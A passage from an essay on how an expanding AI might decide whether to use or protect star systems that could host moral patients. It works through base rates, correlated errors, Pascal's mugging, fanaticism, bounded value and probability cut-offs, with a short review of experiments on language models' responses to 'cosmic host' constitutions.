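The trouble comes from the low base rate, which is the proportion of systems that are inhabited. A flag makes moral patients about 100 times as likely, but 100 times one in a million is still only one in 10,000. If H is 1,000 times R, the protection threshold is one in 1,000, so the AI should use even the flagged systems. Protecting them would prevent 99 million units of harm but forgo a billion units of value. If H were 100,000 times R, protecting the same systems would prevent 9.9 billion units of harm, which would far outweigh the loss.

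The AI can also change the test. Most tests produce a score, and the AI chooses the cut-off above which it protects a system. Suppose the scores of empty and inhabited systems form two bell curves of the same width, with the inhabited curve centred higher. The 99% and 1% above require the centres to be about 4.65 standard deviations apart, with the cut-off halfway between them. The table shows what happens when the AI moves the cut-off, with R = 1 and H = 1,000. Each inhabited system it uses by mistake is a net loss of H − R, or 999.

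| Cut-off | Inhabited systems it uses | Empty systems it protects | Share of flags that are right | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation lower | 44 | 9.2 billion | 1 in 92,000 | 9.2 billion |
| Halfway | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 higher | 9,200 | 44 million | 1 in 490 | 53 million |
| 1.5 higher | 20,400 | 6.5 million | 1 in 83 | 27 million |
| 2 higher | 37,200 | 760,000 | 1 in 13 | 38 million |
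| Protect nothing | 100,000 | None | No flags | 100 million |

The best cut-off is about 1.5 standard deviations above halfway. An AI that follows the R/H rule would therefore choose a policy under which it expects to destroy or exploit one in five inhabited systems. It would know roughly how many systems that is without knowing which ones. Someone who accepts a small risk to the natives of one moon might still object to a policy with about 20,400 expected mistakes, even though the policy only repeats that small risk many times.

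The best cut-off depends heavily on the base rate, so the AI can't choose a sensible one without some idea of how common moral patients are. If one system in 100 is inhabited, the best cut-off falls to half a standard deviation below halfway, and the AI protects about 3.3 billion empty systems while wrongly using 2.4 million inhabited ones. If only one in a trillion is inhabited, the galaxy probably contains none, and the best cut-off is so high that the test would catch an inhabited system only about 2% of the time.

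### How common are inhabited systems?

Estimates of the number of alien civilisations usually start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilisation stays detectable. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) object to the usual practice of using one best guess for each factor. Their toy example has nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, with almost no chance that the galaxy is empty. Using the whole range for each factor gives about a 21% chance that it is empty.

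With ranges based on current science, their model gives a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the Milky Way but a median of only 0.32. A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the expected total, has to use the mean. Most of the harm it expects to do therefore comes from the possibility of a crowded galaxy, although the chance that the galaxy has no other civilisation is slightly above half.

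Those figures were calculated without considering that nobody has detected any aliens. How much that matters depends on what we think we would have seen. If the evidence is only that 1,000 nearby stars show no sign of a civilisation, the mean falls to 2.5 million. If the evidence is that no civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy, the mean falls to 0.072. Across the kinds of evidence that Sandberg and colleagues consider, the chance that we are alone ranges from 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and from 39% to 85% for the observable universe.

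The AI has a reason to favour the lowest of these means. The argument from the absence of settlers would be weak if interstellar settlement were impossible, but an AI that is settling the galaxy knows it is possible. But the argument doesn't apply to creatures that never leave their world, such as any that live under the ice of a moon.

For living things in general, the uncertainty is even greater. Sandberg and colleagues use a distribution with a typical rate of one origin of life per suitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That typical rate is generous and makes their own conclusion harder to reach. The distribution gives about a 51% chance that life exists on more than a tenth of suitable planets and a 45% chance that it exists on fewer than one in a million, which leaves 4% for everything in between. The AI should therefore expect to find life almost everywhere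 or almost nowhere, and visiting a few hundred suitable planets would usually show which, provided it can recognise life with its instruments.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. If a civilisation can evolve only through several very unlikely steps, most should arise much later than ours, on planets around long-lived stars. They suggest that "loud" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they control, will soon fill the universe, so a civilisation can find an empty sky only if it appears before then. Fitting this model to the data gives about one loud civilisation per million galaxies.

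Quiet civilisations could be more common than loud ones, but Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate implies that we should expect even one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet ones for each loud one. For one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million, assuming that each lasts a million years. Someone optimistic about humanity's chances of expanding can't easily accept such ratios. In a Twitter poll that one of the team ran on those chances, the median answer corresponded to a ratio of about 2.5, which would mean fewer than one civilisation in the history of every 4,000 galaxies like ours.

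The totals are still large for an AI that goes beyond one galaxy. At a ratio of 2.5, 10²² stars could include up to about 25 million places where a quiet civilisation has arisen and 25,000 where one is still active. The AI would then come across about 1,000 dead civilisations for every living one. Some of these dead civilisations might have left machines running, and the AI would have to decide whether those machines were moral patients.

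Simpler creatures could be far more numerous than civilisations. If only one in 100 planets with complex animals goes on to produce technology, those that don't outnumber those that do by about 100 to one. On a sentientist view these animals could be moral patients, so the AI can't use the figures for civilisations as its base rate for moral patients.

Some recent work is more optimistic that other civilisations exist. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) uses humanity's existence as a data point in a statistical count and finds that being alone in the observable universe is "disfavored". However, its lower limit for a single galaxy is only 8 × 10⁻¹³ civilisations. The result also depends on treating our own existence as evidence. Sandberg and colleagues discount a similar argument, based on how early life appeared on Earth, because only planets where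 life arose have anyone to make the argument. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that searches for galaxy-scale energy use can't rule out machines that expand quietly. If such machines exist, the AI might meet them often, even in a galaxy with few living things.

### Independent and shared error

An AI with a 1% chance of misjudging each inhabited system might make errors for unrelated reasons, such as a faulty sensor at one star and a dust storm at another. Or a single flaw, such as a rule that only carbon-based life can feel anything, might determine its judgment of every system.

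If the 100,000 inhabited systems each have an independent 1% chance of being misjudged, the AI loses about 1,000 of them. The standard deviation is

√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31,

so the number lost would almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If one flaw decides every case, there is a 99% chance that the AI loses none and a 1% chance that it loses all 100,000. The expected loss is again 1,000, but the standard deviation is almost 10,000.

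Real errors would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Even if the correlation between errors at any two systems is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 31 to about 1,000, which is as large as the expected loss.

The expected loss is the same whether errors are independent or shared, because expected values add either way. Each of the 100,000 systems has a 1% chance of one loss, so the expected total is 1,000 losses. On a risk-neutral view that gives every inhabited system the same weight, only that total matters, so independent and shared error are equally bad. They may also be equally bad on a view based on what each native could complain about, since every native faces the same 1% risk in both cases.

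Someone who values the variety of life in the universe would prefer independent risks to a shared one. Suppose value grows with the square root of the number of inhabited systems that survive, because each new kind of life adds less variety than the last. A 1% chance of losing all of them is then as bad as losing 1,990 for certain, so the AI should be willing to accept almost twice the expected losses to replace the shared risk with independent ones. Someone who gives priority to preventing the very worst outcomes would accept even higher expected losses.

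But shared error looks better to someone who mainly wants the AI never to destroy an inhabited world. One shared flaw leaves a 99% chance that it never does, while independent errors would almost certainly lead it to destroy about 1,000. So a risk-averse person could prefer either pattern, depending on whether they most want to avoid losing everything or to avoid doing any wrong at all.

A single flaw can also cause false alarms in every system. If such a flaw has a 1% chance of making the AI see minds everywhere, the expected loss is a billion systems, about as many as the test above flagged by mistake. But this expected loss comes from a small chance that the AI leaves the whole galaxy unused, at least until it finds the mistake.

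#### Where a shared error could come from

A theory of consciousness is one likely source, because an AI would probably use the same theory everywhere. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts such theories by which of five levels of description they treat as critical for consciousness: behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of cause and effect, the organisation of a living organism, and the organism's relation to its environment. It then combines confidence in each level with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, the resulting credence that they are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8 under different assumptions, and it depends as much on the confidence in each level as on how one reads the evidence.

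Chandaria and colleagues warn that these figures show how sensitive the result is to assumptions and don't establish an empirical range for the probability of consciousness. The figures are also about AI systems on Earth, but the same problem would arise for alien machines. An AI with a protection threshold of 10% would protect all machines of a certain kind under some of these assumptions and none under others. If the chosen assumptions were wrong, it would repeat the mistake wherever it met that kind of machine.

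Collecting more observations doesn't correct a flaw they all share. Sandberg and colleagues make this point about searches for aliens, distinguishing individual failures from systematic ones. Suppose every system in a galaxy is inhabited, and a search misses the inhabitants of each system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten empty results in ten searches is only one in 10 billion. But if there is a 1% chance that the search can't recognise this kind of life at all, the probability of getting only empty results is at least 1%, even after a million searches.

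The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. An AI that can't recognise a certain kind of life will report system after system as empty and conclude that life is rare. It will then raise its cut-off, which would be right if life really were rare, and so dismiss the faint signals that might have exposed the problem.

#### Could the AI correct itself?

One advantage of shared errors is that finding one can reveal all the others. If the AI discovers that a crystal it had dismissed as a mineral can suffer, it can reconsider every similar crystal. But if it finds a faulty sensor at one star, it learns almost nothing about its decisions elsewhere.

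The correction might arrive too late, though. Suppose the AI's frontier moves outwards at 80% of the speed of light and its home base discovers a flaw 10,000 years after launch. A message sent at the speed of light needs another 40,000 years to reach the frontier. By then the frontier is five times as far out as when the flaw was discovered and, in a flat disc of stars like the Milky Way, the AI has settled about 25 times as many systems. If the frontier moves at half the speed of light, the number of settled systems grows about fourfold before the message arrives. At 99%, the message needs 990,000 years, and the AI crosses the galaxy long before it arrives. Faster expansion wastes less starlight but makes a shared error much harder to stop.

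A policy might change as an AI copies itself across many star systems. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article about a preprint by the astronomer David Kipping, describes the worry that copying errors could build up in self-replicating probes until some become destructive. The number of errors in a probe's instructions depends on how many successive copies separate them from the original. If every probe makes two copies, 37 rounds of doubling are enough to reach 10¹¹ systems. If each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of altering the policy, about 3.7 million of those systems would have altered policies. At the same error rate, if the AI instead crossed the galaxy in 10,000 short hops and copied itself at each one, about 1% of the probes at the far end would have altered policies.

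Copying errors would remove a shared flaw from some copies only by accident, and many of these errors would make the policy worse. An AI could prevent them by comparing each copy with the original, but that would also preserve the original's mistakes.

### What language models do with cosmic norms

If an AI's policy came from its training, the habits of current language models might hint at the kind of shared error to expect. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports experiments on how such models weigh human interests against the norms of Bostrom's "cosmic host".

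The experiments used "constitutions", long documents that set out what a model should value. They started with a 37-clause imitation of an early constitution by the AI company Anthropic. Language models playing six ethical delegates proposed changes to every clause. According to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the project's web page, the delegates were a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School and a representative of the cosmic host. The experiments then combined the proposals into two constitutions, one written with 10% credence in a cosmic host and the other with 90%.

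The experimenter then included the constitutions in several models' instructions and had the models respond to 30 scenarios, which language models had written using material from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each scenario, a model chose between an answer that put human welfare first, one that put reducing suffering first, and one that followed cosmic norms. The models also answered without a constitution, to show how much the constitutions changed their choices.

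Without a constitution, most models rarely chose the cosmic answer. Anthropic's Claude models leaned towards human welfare, although Opus 4.6 chose it about 20 percentage points less often than Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 leaned strongly towards reducing suffering. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18% of the time, compared with 3% to 7% for the Opus models and 0% to 11% for the GPT models.

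The constitution with 90% credence raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of cosmic answers to 35%, while the one with 10% credence lowered it by 15 points. Opus 4.6 barely moved. Opus 4.5 gave up 18 points of its preference for human welfare, but 15 of those went to reducing suffering and only about four to cosmic norms. A further constitution left out all mention of aliens, simulations and human welfare, and asked models to choose as if they were setting a policy for many similar agents. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of cosmic answers by 25 points, which suggests that the model was responding to more than the science-fiction vocabulary. (That constitution also lacked the strict priority on preventing suffering, which could explain part of the increase.)

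That priority affected the results in a scenario involving trillions of simulated agents in intense suffering. Several models that had chosen the cosmic answer without a constitution switched to preventing the suffering when given the 90% version. They cited the constitution's rule that preventing severe harm to conscious beings comes first, so they were following the document, though not the part the experiment was meant to test.

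The models' preferences also showed up in longer conversations. In one debate, Claude Opus 4.1 had instructions to be sympathetic to the cosmic host but essentially gave in to its critic by about the twentieth turn. The post describes "persistent anthropocentrism dressed in cosmic language" across these conversations. The models also tended to favour restraint, such as not broadcasting to aliens and not expanding aggressively.

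The evidence is thin. Most results come from three runs of the same 30 scenarios, so if a model consistently changes its answer to one scenario, the result moves by about three percentage points. Opus 4.6's three-point shift towards cosmic norms could come from a single scenario, and Gemini 3 Pro's 17-point shift could come from about five. The post acknowledges that models may be matching patterns instead of reasoning, and that the effects of further training could be quite different from those of instructions in a prompt. Its results for open models were inconclusive.

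The experiments also did not measure whether models attribute moral status. A model that puts human welfare first may fully accept that the aliens in a scenario are moral patients but give them less weight, which would lower H and leave p unchanged. No scenario required a model to estimate the chance that an unfamiliar thing had a mind, test that estimate, and then decide what to do with a star.

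The variation between versions may be more relevant to a future AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose human welfare and the reduction of suffering more often than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, and chose cosmic norms less often. If similar differences persisted in much more capable systems, the treatment of a whole galaxy could depend on which version someone happened to launch.

### Different policies in different regions

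An AI could divide the galaxy into regions and use a different policy in each. Suppose 100,000 inhabited systems are split equally among the regions, and each policy has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that causes the AI to lose every inhabited system in its region. The expected loss is 1,000 systems however many regions there are, but adding regions makes the AI less likely to lose every system and more likely to lose at least some.

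| Regions | Chance that every region fails | Chance that at least one fails | Inhabited systems lost in each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 99.996% | 100 |

Ten regions are enough to make total loss almost impossible. With 1,000 regions, some failure is almost certain, but each failure destroys only a thousandth of the inhabited systems. This trade-off suits someone who values the survival of many kinds of life, but not someone who wants the AI never to destroy an inhabited world.

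The tiny numbers in the second column depend on the policies failing independently, which is unlikely if they have the same designers, training data or sensors. If half of each region's 1% risk comes from a flaw that all the policies share, the chance of total loss can't fall below 0.5%, even with a million regions. Using models from different companies might help a little, but they all learn from much the same human writing.

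Using several policies can also increase the expected loss if some are worse than others. Suppose the AI's best policy has a 1% chance of a flaw and the nine alternatives each have a 5% chance. Using all ten instead of only the best one raises the expected loss from 1,000 systems to 4,600. Someone who values survivors by the square root of their number would accept an expected loss of at most 1,990 systems to avoid the risk of one flaw affecting every system, so even they should prefer the single policy.

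Varying only the cut-off between regions makes little sense when the AI knows the base rate and the accuracy of its test. In the first table of this section, using a cut-off of one standard deviation above halfway in half the galaxy and two in the other half would produce a loss of about 46 million, compared with 27 million for using 1.5 everywhere. Regional variation is more useful for assumptions the AI can't test, such as which theory of consciousness is right.

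Even then, the AI may do better by combining the theories within one policy. Suppose it gives each of Chandaria and colleagues' five levels a 20% chance of being the critical one and finds a machine that counts as a moral patient only if one particular level is critical. The machine has a 20% chance of being a moral patient, so at a threshold of 0.1% the AI should protect it everywhere. Giving each region a different theory would leave such machines unprotected in four regions out of five. If the threshold were 50%, a combined policy would protect none of them, while the regional approach would guarantee that some survived.

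Regions with different policies could also compete. Hanson and colleagues argue that when there is new territory to take, selection tends to favour behaviour that helps a group expand. Suppose each settled system sends out two probes, and one region's policy makes 1% of its probes stop without settling. After 37 rounds, that region has about 31% fewer systems than a region that protects nothing. If 9% of its probes stop, it has about 97% fewer. The AI could prevent this by sending those probes on to other stars or by fixing the borders in advance, but it would have to enforce those rules everywhere, so all the regions would need to share at least one policy.

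## Very small probabilities and very large stakes

In the cases so far, the AI has had some reason to suspect that something it found might have a mind. But the R/H rule can be applied without such a reason, because it requires only a probability. An AI that never rules anything out completely can assign at least a tiny probability to minds almost anywhere.

### Minds in the plasma

Suppose the AI assigns a one-in-a-trillion chance to a star's plasma hosting 10⁴⁰ minds, all of which would die if it used the star. The expected loss from using the star is 10⁻¹² × 10⁴⁰ = 10²⁸ minds, a thousand times the 10²⁵ it forgoes by leaving the star alone. So it should leave the star alone, and because plasma is much the same everywhere, it should leave every other star alone too. Across 10²² stars, it would forgo 10⁴⁷ minds to protect beings that almost certainly don't exist.

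Now suppose the AI gives an equally small chance to undiscovered physics that would let the star run 10⁶⁰ happy minds, about a thousand for every atom in the Sun. R rises to 10⁴⁸, so the AI should use the star even if it is certain that the plasma is full of minds, though someone can always reverse that conclusion by proposing a bigger number.

| Hypotheses the AI takes into account | Expected minds lost by using the star | Expected minds gained | Verdict |
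|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary physics only | 0 | 10²⁵ | Use |
| Also a 10⁻¹² chance of 10⁴⁰ minds in the plasma | 10²⁸ | 10²⁵ | Protect |
| Also a 10⁻¹² chance that the star could run 10⁶⁰ minds | 10²⁸ | 10⁴⁸ | Use |
| Also a 10⁻¹² chance of 10⁸⁰ minds in the plasma | 10⁶⁸ | 10⁴⁸ | Protect |

Opposing hypotheses about vast numbers of minds cancel out only if the AI gives them almost exactly equal credence. If there might be 10⁶⁰ minds on each side, and the AI thinks one side is just 0.1% more likely than the other, the difference is still worth 10⁴⁵ minds.

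### The mugger's offer

The best-known version of this problem is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, claims to have magical powers, and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal values happy days of life without any upper limit, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one such day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected profit is nearly 100 days, so he hands over the wallet.

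Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal sensibly answered that the mugger had a one-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. Baumann (2009) remarks in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. The mugger instead gets around it by asking how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant, and naming the prize only after Pascal has answered.

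The AI could apply Pascal's earlier answer to the plasma, assigning lower probabilities to larger numbers of minds. It would have to put the chance of 10⁴⁰ minds below 10⁻¹⁵, and the chance of 10⁶⁰ below 10⁻³⁵. Physics gives some reason to do so, because if 10⁴⁰ minds shared the Sun's output, each would have 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts, about 500 trillion times less than a human brain uses.

But on some theories, the number of minds can grow without more energy. Sebo asks whether each of an octopus's several brains might be a moral subject, as well as the whole octopus. If overlapping parts can each be a subject, a star could contain far more subjects than atoms. An AI makes Pascal's mistake if it gives this theory a one-in-a-trillion chance before counting the parts.

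Someone might also deliberately exploit the AI's concern for large stakes, for example by broadcasting that 10⁴⁰ minds live in a star they want. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for errors in his own estimates of expected utility, and the two discuss how far this would help him plan against future muggings. An AI could likewise commit before launch to ignoring claims it can't check, which would give others less reason to make them. This commitment wouldn't help it decide how to treat the plasma, because that case doesn't involve a claim from anyone.

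Very large stakes can arise without magic or strange physics. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. An ordinary star could support 10²⁵ minds, which is also a vast number, but the AI has far better evidence for them than for minds in the plasma.

### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard for an AI to refuse to let tiny probabilities decide anything. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹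 of living another day.

Each trade looks good, but the whole series looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure good, however large, a big enough prize is better even at an arbitrarily tiny probability.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for even a tiny drop in its probability.
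- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" concentrates on two views, recklessness and timidity. A reckless person will give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a better one, if the better one is large enough. A timid person will sometimes refuse a slightly less likely good, however much larger it is. In the paper's example, a devil offers a dying person a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years of happy life on offer by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After about 27,600 trades, the chance has fallen from certainty to one in a trillion, the same as the chance assumed here that the plasma contains minds. The argument also works for harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

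Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism for disasters as well as benefits. A fanatical AI could therefore fixate on a tiny chance of killing plasma minds or on a tiny chance of creating 10⁶⁰ happy ones.

### Accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept fanaticism. In his main example, $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. His own intuition favours saving the life, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of being a false match as when it had a one-in-a-million chance.

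He also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to inconsistency. Suppose the AI would always take a sure gain of 1,000 lives over a one-in-a-trillion chance of any number of lives. If it would give up one sure life for the same chance of a large enough number, then multiplying the lives in both options by 1,000 reverses its choice, although the two decisions have the same structure. If it wouldn't give up even one life, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a tiny amount of value at the higher one is at least as good as any amount at the lower one.

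Fanaticism has its own technical problems. Suppose the AI gives a one-in-a-trillion chance to 10⁴⁰ minds in the plasma, one in 10 trillion to 10⁴¹, one in 100 trillion to 10⁴², and so on. Each step adds another 10²⁸ expected minds and the steps never end, so H has no finite value. This is a form of the St Petersburg gamble, a puzzle about a bet with an infinite expected payoff. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories must violate at least one very plausible principle about such gambles. If the AI keeps the more compelling principle, it has to rank the gamble above every outcome the gamble could produce.

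Infinite stakes make the problem worse. If there is any chance that the plasma hosts infinitely many minds, the protection threshold falls to zero, and if the AI also sees some chance of creating infinitely many minds, R/H is undefined. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a technologically mature civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly everything on researching infinite payoffs. It becomes increasingly confident that such payoffs are impossible, but never confident enough to stop. A fanatical AI might spend its stars' resources the same way, and the icy moons would hardly affect its decisions.

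### Putting a limit on value

The AI could instead limit how much any number of minds can matter. Suppose that nothing gained or lost at one star can count for more than 10³⁰ ordinary minds. The group of 10⁴⁰ plasma minds then has an expected value of only 10¹⁸, and so does the group of 10⁶⁰ happy ones. That is a ten-millionth of what the star is worth under ordinary physics, so the AI uses the star.

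Diminishing returns alone wouldn't stop very small chances of huge outcomes from outweighing certain ones, because value can grow ever more slowly without having a limit. If value grew with the logarithm of the number of minds, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough number of minds could still outweigh the certainty of 10²⁵ minds, though the larger number would need about 25 trillion digits.

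The limit is hard to choose. With a limit of 10³⁸, the plasma minds would again outweigh the star's ordinary value if the AI ignored the 10⁶⁰ happy ones. A limit on suffering is also less plausible than a limit on happiness because, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. But if the AI applies a limit only to happiness, a tiny chance of torturing the plasma minds keeps its full weight while the 10⁶⁰ happy minds lose most of theirs, and the AI has to protect every star.

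If the limit applies to the total value of the universe rather than to each star, the AI's choice depends on distant galaxies. Once it has filled 10²² stars with happy minds, the universe is so close to the limit that neither another 10²⁵ minds nor the deaths of ten billion natives would noticeably change its value. Beckstead and Thomas object that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty couldn't be trivial just because wonderful things happened long ago in other galaxies.

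Even with a limit on value, very unlikely possibilities can determine the best choice. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia can't quite rule out a conspiracy that hid a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit and helping people now adds almost nothing. So an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real can be better than one that helps everyone only if it isn't. For the AI, the unlikely possibility might be that all its digital minds are zombies. What it does with one more star hardly matters if they are conscious, but if they are zombies, the natives matter a great deal and more digital minds are worth nothing. The AI should therefore spare the natives, which may be the right choice, but it is strange that the reason is a possibility the AI thinks is extremely unlikely.

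The AI would also have to be very sure that value has a limit. Suppose it is 99% confident in a limit of 10³⁰ and 1% confident that there is none, and that both views agree on what one mind is worth. Averaging the two views still gives the plasma 1% of 10²⁸, or 10²⁶ minds, ten times the star's ordinary value. Beckstead and Thomas show more generally that if the AI handles moral uncertainty with expected utility theory and respects unanimous agreement among its theories, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes the AI reckless.

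### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. If the AI ignores every possibility less likely than one in a billion, it leaves both the plasma minds and the 10⁶⁰ happy minds out of its calculation and uses the star.

As it stands, the rule of ignoring very small probabilities depends on how finely the AI divides the possibilities. Suppose an icy moon has a 1% chance of hosting moral patients, and the AI splits that chance equally among a trillion possible population sizes. Each size then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, so the AI could ignore each one separately and dismantle the moon.

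Beckstead and Thomas fix the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. If the AI ignores the worst billionth and the best billionth of the possibilities, it still disregards the plasma, but it counts the 1% chance on the moon no matter how finely it divides that chance.

This rule still has a sharp cut-off, so creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also doesn't prevent muggings, because a chance of 1.1 in a billion can still determine the choice if the number of minds is large enough. Wilkinson adds that an AI with limited computing power could not estimate its probabilities precisely enough to know whether they fall above or below the cut-off.

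His more surprising objection depends on the AI's uncertainty about the rest of the universe. Suppose the AI cares about total value, and its uncertainty about what exists elsewhere spans far more than 10³⁷ minds. Using the star adds 10²⁵ minds for certain, but raises the chance that the total passes any given level by less than one in a trillion. Leaving the star alone has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving so many minds that the total passes almost any level. If the uncertainty has the right shape, leaving the star alone makes the total at least as likely to reach any given level, and more likely to reach some. Even someone who normally ignores small chances would then find it very hard to deny that leaving the star alone is the better option.

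But if the AI learned exactly how much value the rest of the universe contained, it would no longer be uncertain and would go back to ignoring the plasma. So it leaves the star alone even though it knows in advance that a complete survey of other galaxies would change its mind, whatever the survey found. Wilkinson, whose own example uses uncertainty about the ancient Indus Valley, finds this inconsistency far more absurd than fanaticism. An AI could avoid it by considering only the difference its own choice makes, but Beckstead and Thomas note that this approach has problems of its own. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that the intuitions against fanaticism can't be maintained in full generality.

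### Cut-offs for sentience

Sebo's one-in-a-thousand bar for considering a being at all is a kind of cut-off. Sebo and Long (2023) use that figure in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* only to be generous to sceptics, and they think the real threshold for a "non-negligible" chance of consciousness is much lower. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, refer instead to a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sebo says we should ask whether there is a reasonable, non-negligible chance that a being matters, not whether it definitely or even probably does. He doesn't think we can say exactly where that line falls.

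If an AI used 0.1% as a strict cut-off for protection, it would protect a site only when p was above both R/H and 0.1%. Raising H beyond 1,000 times R would then make no difference. The plasma's probability, one in a trillion, would be a billion times too low.

Another problem with a cut-off for sentience is that it removes the plasma minds from H but leaves the 10⁶⁰ happy minds in R. With R at 10⁴⁸, the AI would take any star with fewer than 10⁴⁸ inhabitants, even if it was certain that they were all moral patients. An AI that ignores tiny chances of harming minds should also ignore equally tiny chances of creating them.

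### One being, one system or the whole policy

Suppose a billion systems each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of being inhabited. An AI that ignores any chance below 0.1% would treat every system as uninhabited. If it used them all, it should expect about 1,000 to be inhabited, and the chance that it harms nobody would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

The R/H rule doesn't have this problem. Using all billion systems gains a billion times R and causes an expected harm of 1,000 times H, so the AI should protect them if H is more than a million times R. It would reach the same answer by considering the systems one at a time. With a cut-off, the answer depends on how the systems are grouped. A batch of 1,000 such systems has just under a 0.1% chance of containing anyone, so the AI ignores it, while the chance for a batch of 1,001 is just above the cut-off.

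The same question arises within a single star system. A moon might have a trillion creatures of one kind, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient. Because they are of one kind, probably either all of them are sentient or none are, so the chance that any are sentient stays close to one in a million. If their chances were independent, about a million of them would be sentient, and ignoring each creature because its own chance is small would be a serious mistake.

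The case for applying a probability cut-off to each decision is also weaker for an AI than for a person. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny probabilities partly because we live only once, so we don't make enough decisions for very unlikely gambles to succeed. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many agents, enough for even very unlikely gambles to succeed eventually. An AI that visits billions of star systems could make that many decisions by itself.

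This reply works for the billion systems because their chances are independent, but it doesn't work for the plasma. If one star's plasma can't host minds, the plasma of similar stars almost certainly can't either, so the chance of harm stays at about one in a trillion even if the AI visits 10²² stars. With a cut-off for the whole policy, the AI would therefore have to count the billion systems, where it is almost certain to harm someone, but could still ignore the plasma.

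Such a cut-off has to apply to the combined probability of everything the AI ignores, not to each strange hypothesis separately. If the AI can think of a million independent possibilities as unlikely as minds in the plasma, the chance that at least one is true is about one in a million. If the cut-off were one in a billion, the AI could ignore only about a thousand of them.

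## Choices between full use and full protection

In most of the examples so far, the AI has had to choose between using a star system and leaving it alone. It could usually do something in between, such as studying what it finds first or building around it. These options change the costs, and therefore the threshold.

Suppose an intermediate option costs c compared with full use, and does harm h if moral patients are there. Its expected value is

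R − c − ph.

The intermediate option is better than full use when p > c/(H − h) and better than full protection when p < (R − c)/h, so it is the best choice between these two thresholds.

The earlier values of R = 1 and H = 1,000 gave a single threshold of 0.1%. Sparing an inhabited planet and keeping it lit might use half a percent of the star's light, so c is 0.005. If 1% of the harm remains because the AI may have misjudged what the inhabitants need, h is 10. With the same R and H, sparing the planet is then the best option for any p between about 0.0005% and 10%. An AI that can't tell whether p is 0.01% or 5% should therefore spare the planet in either case.

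This depends on how much harm remains. If taking the star deprives the inhabitants of a great future, h might be 500, which lowers the upper threshold to about 0.2%. Above that threshold, the AI should leave the whole system alone.

### What the intermediate options do

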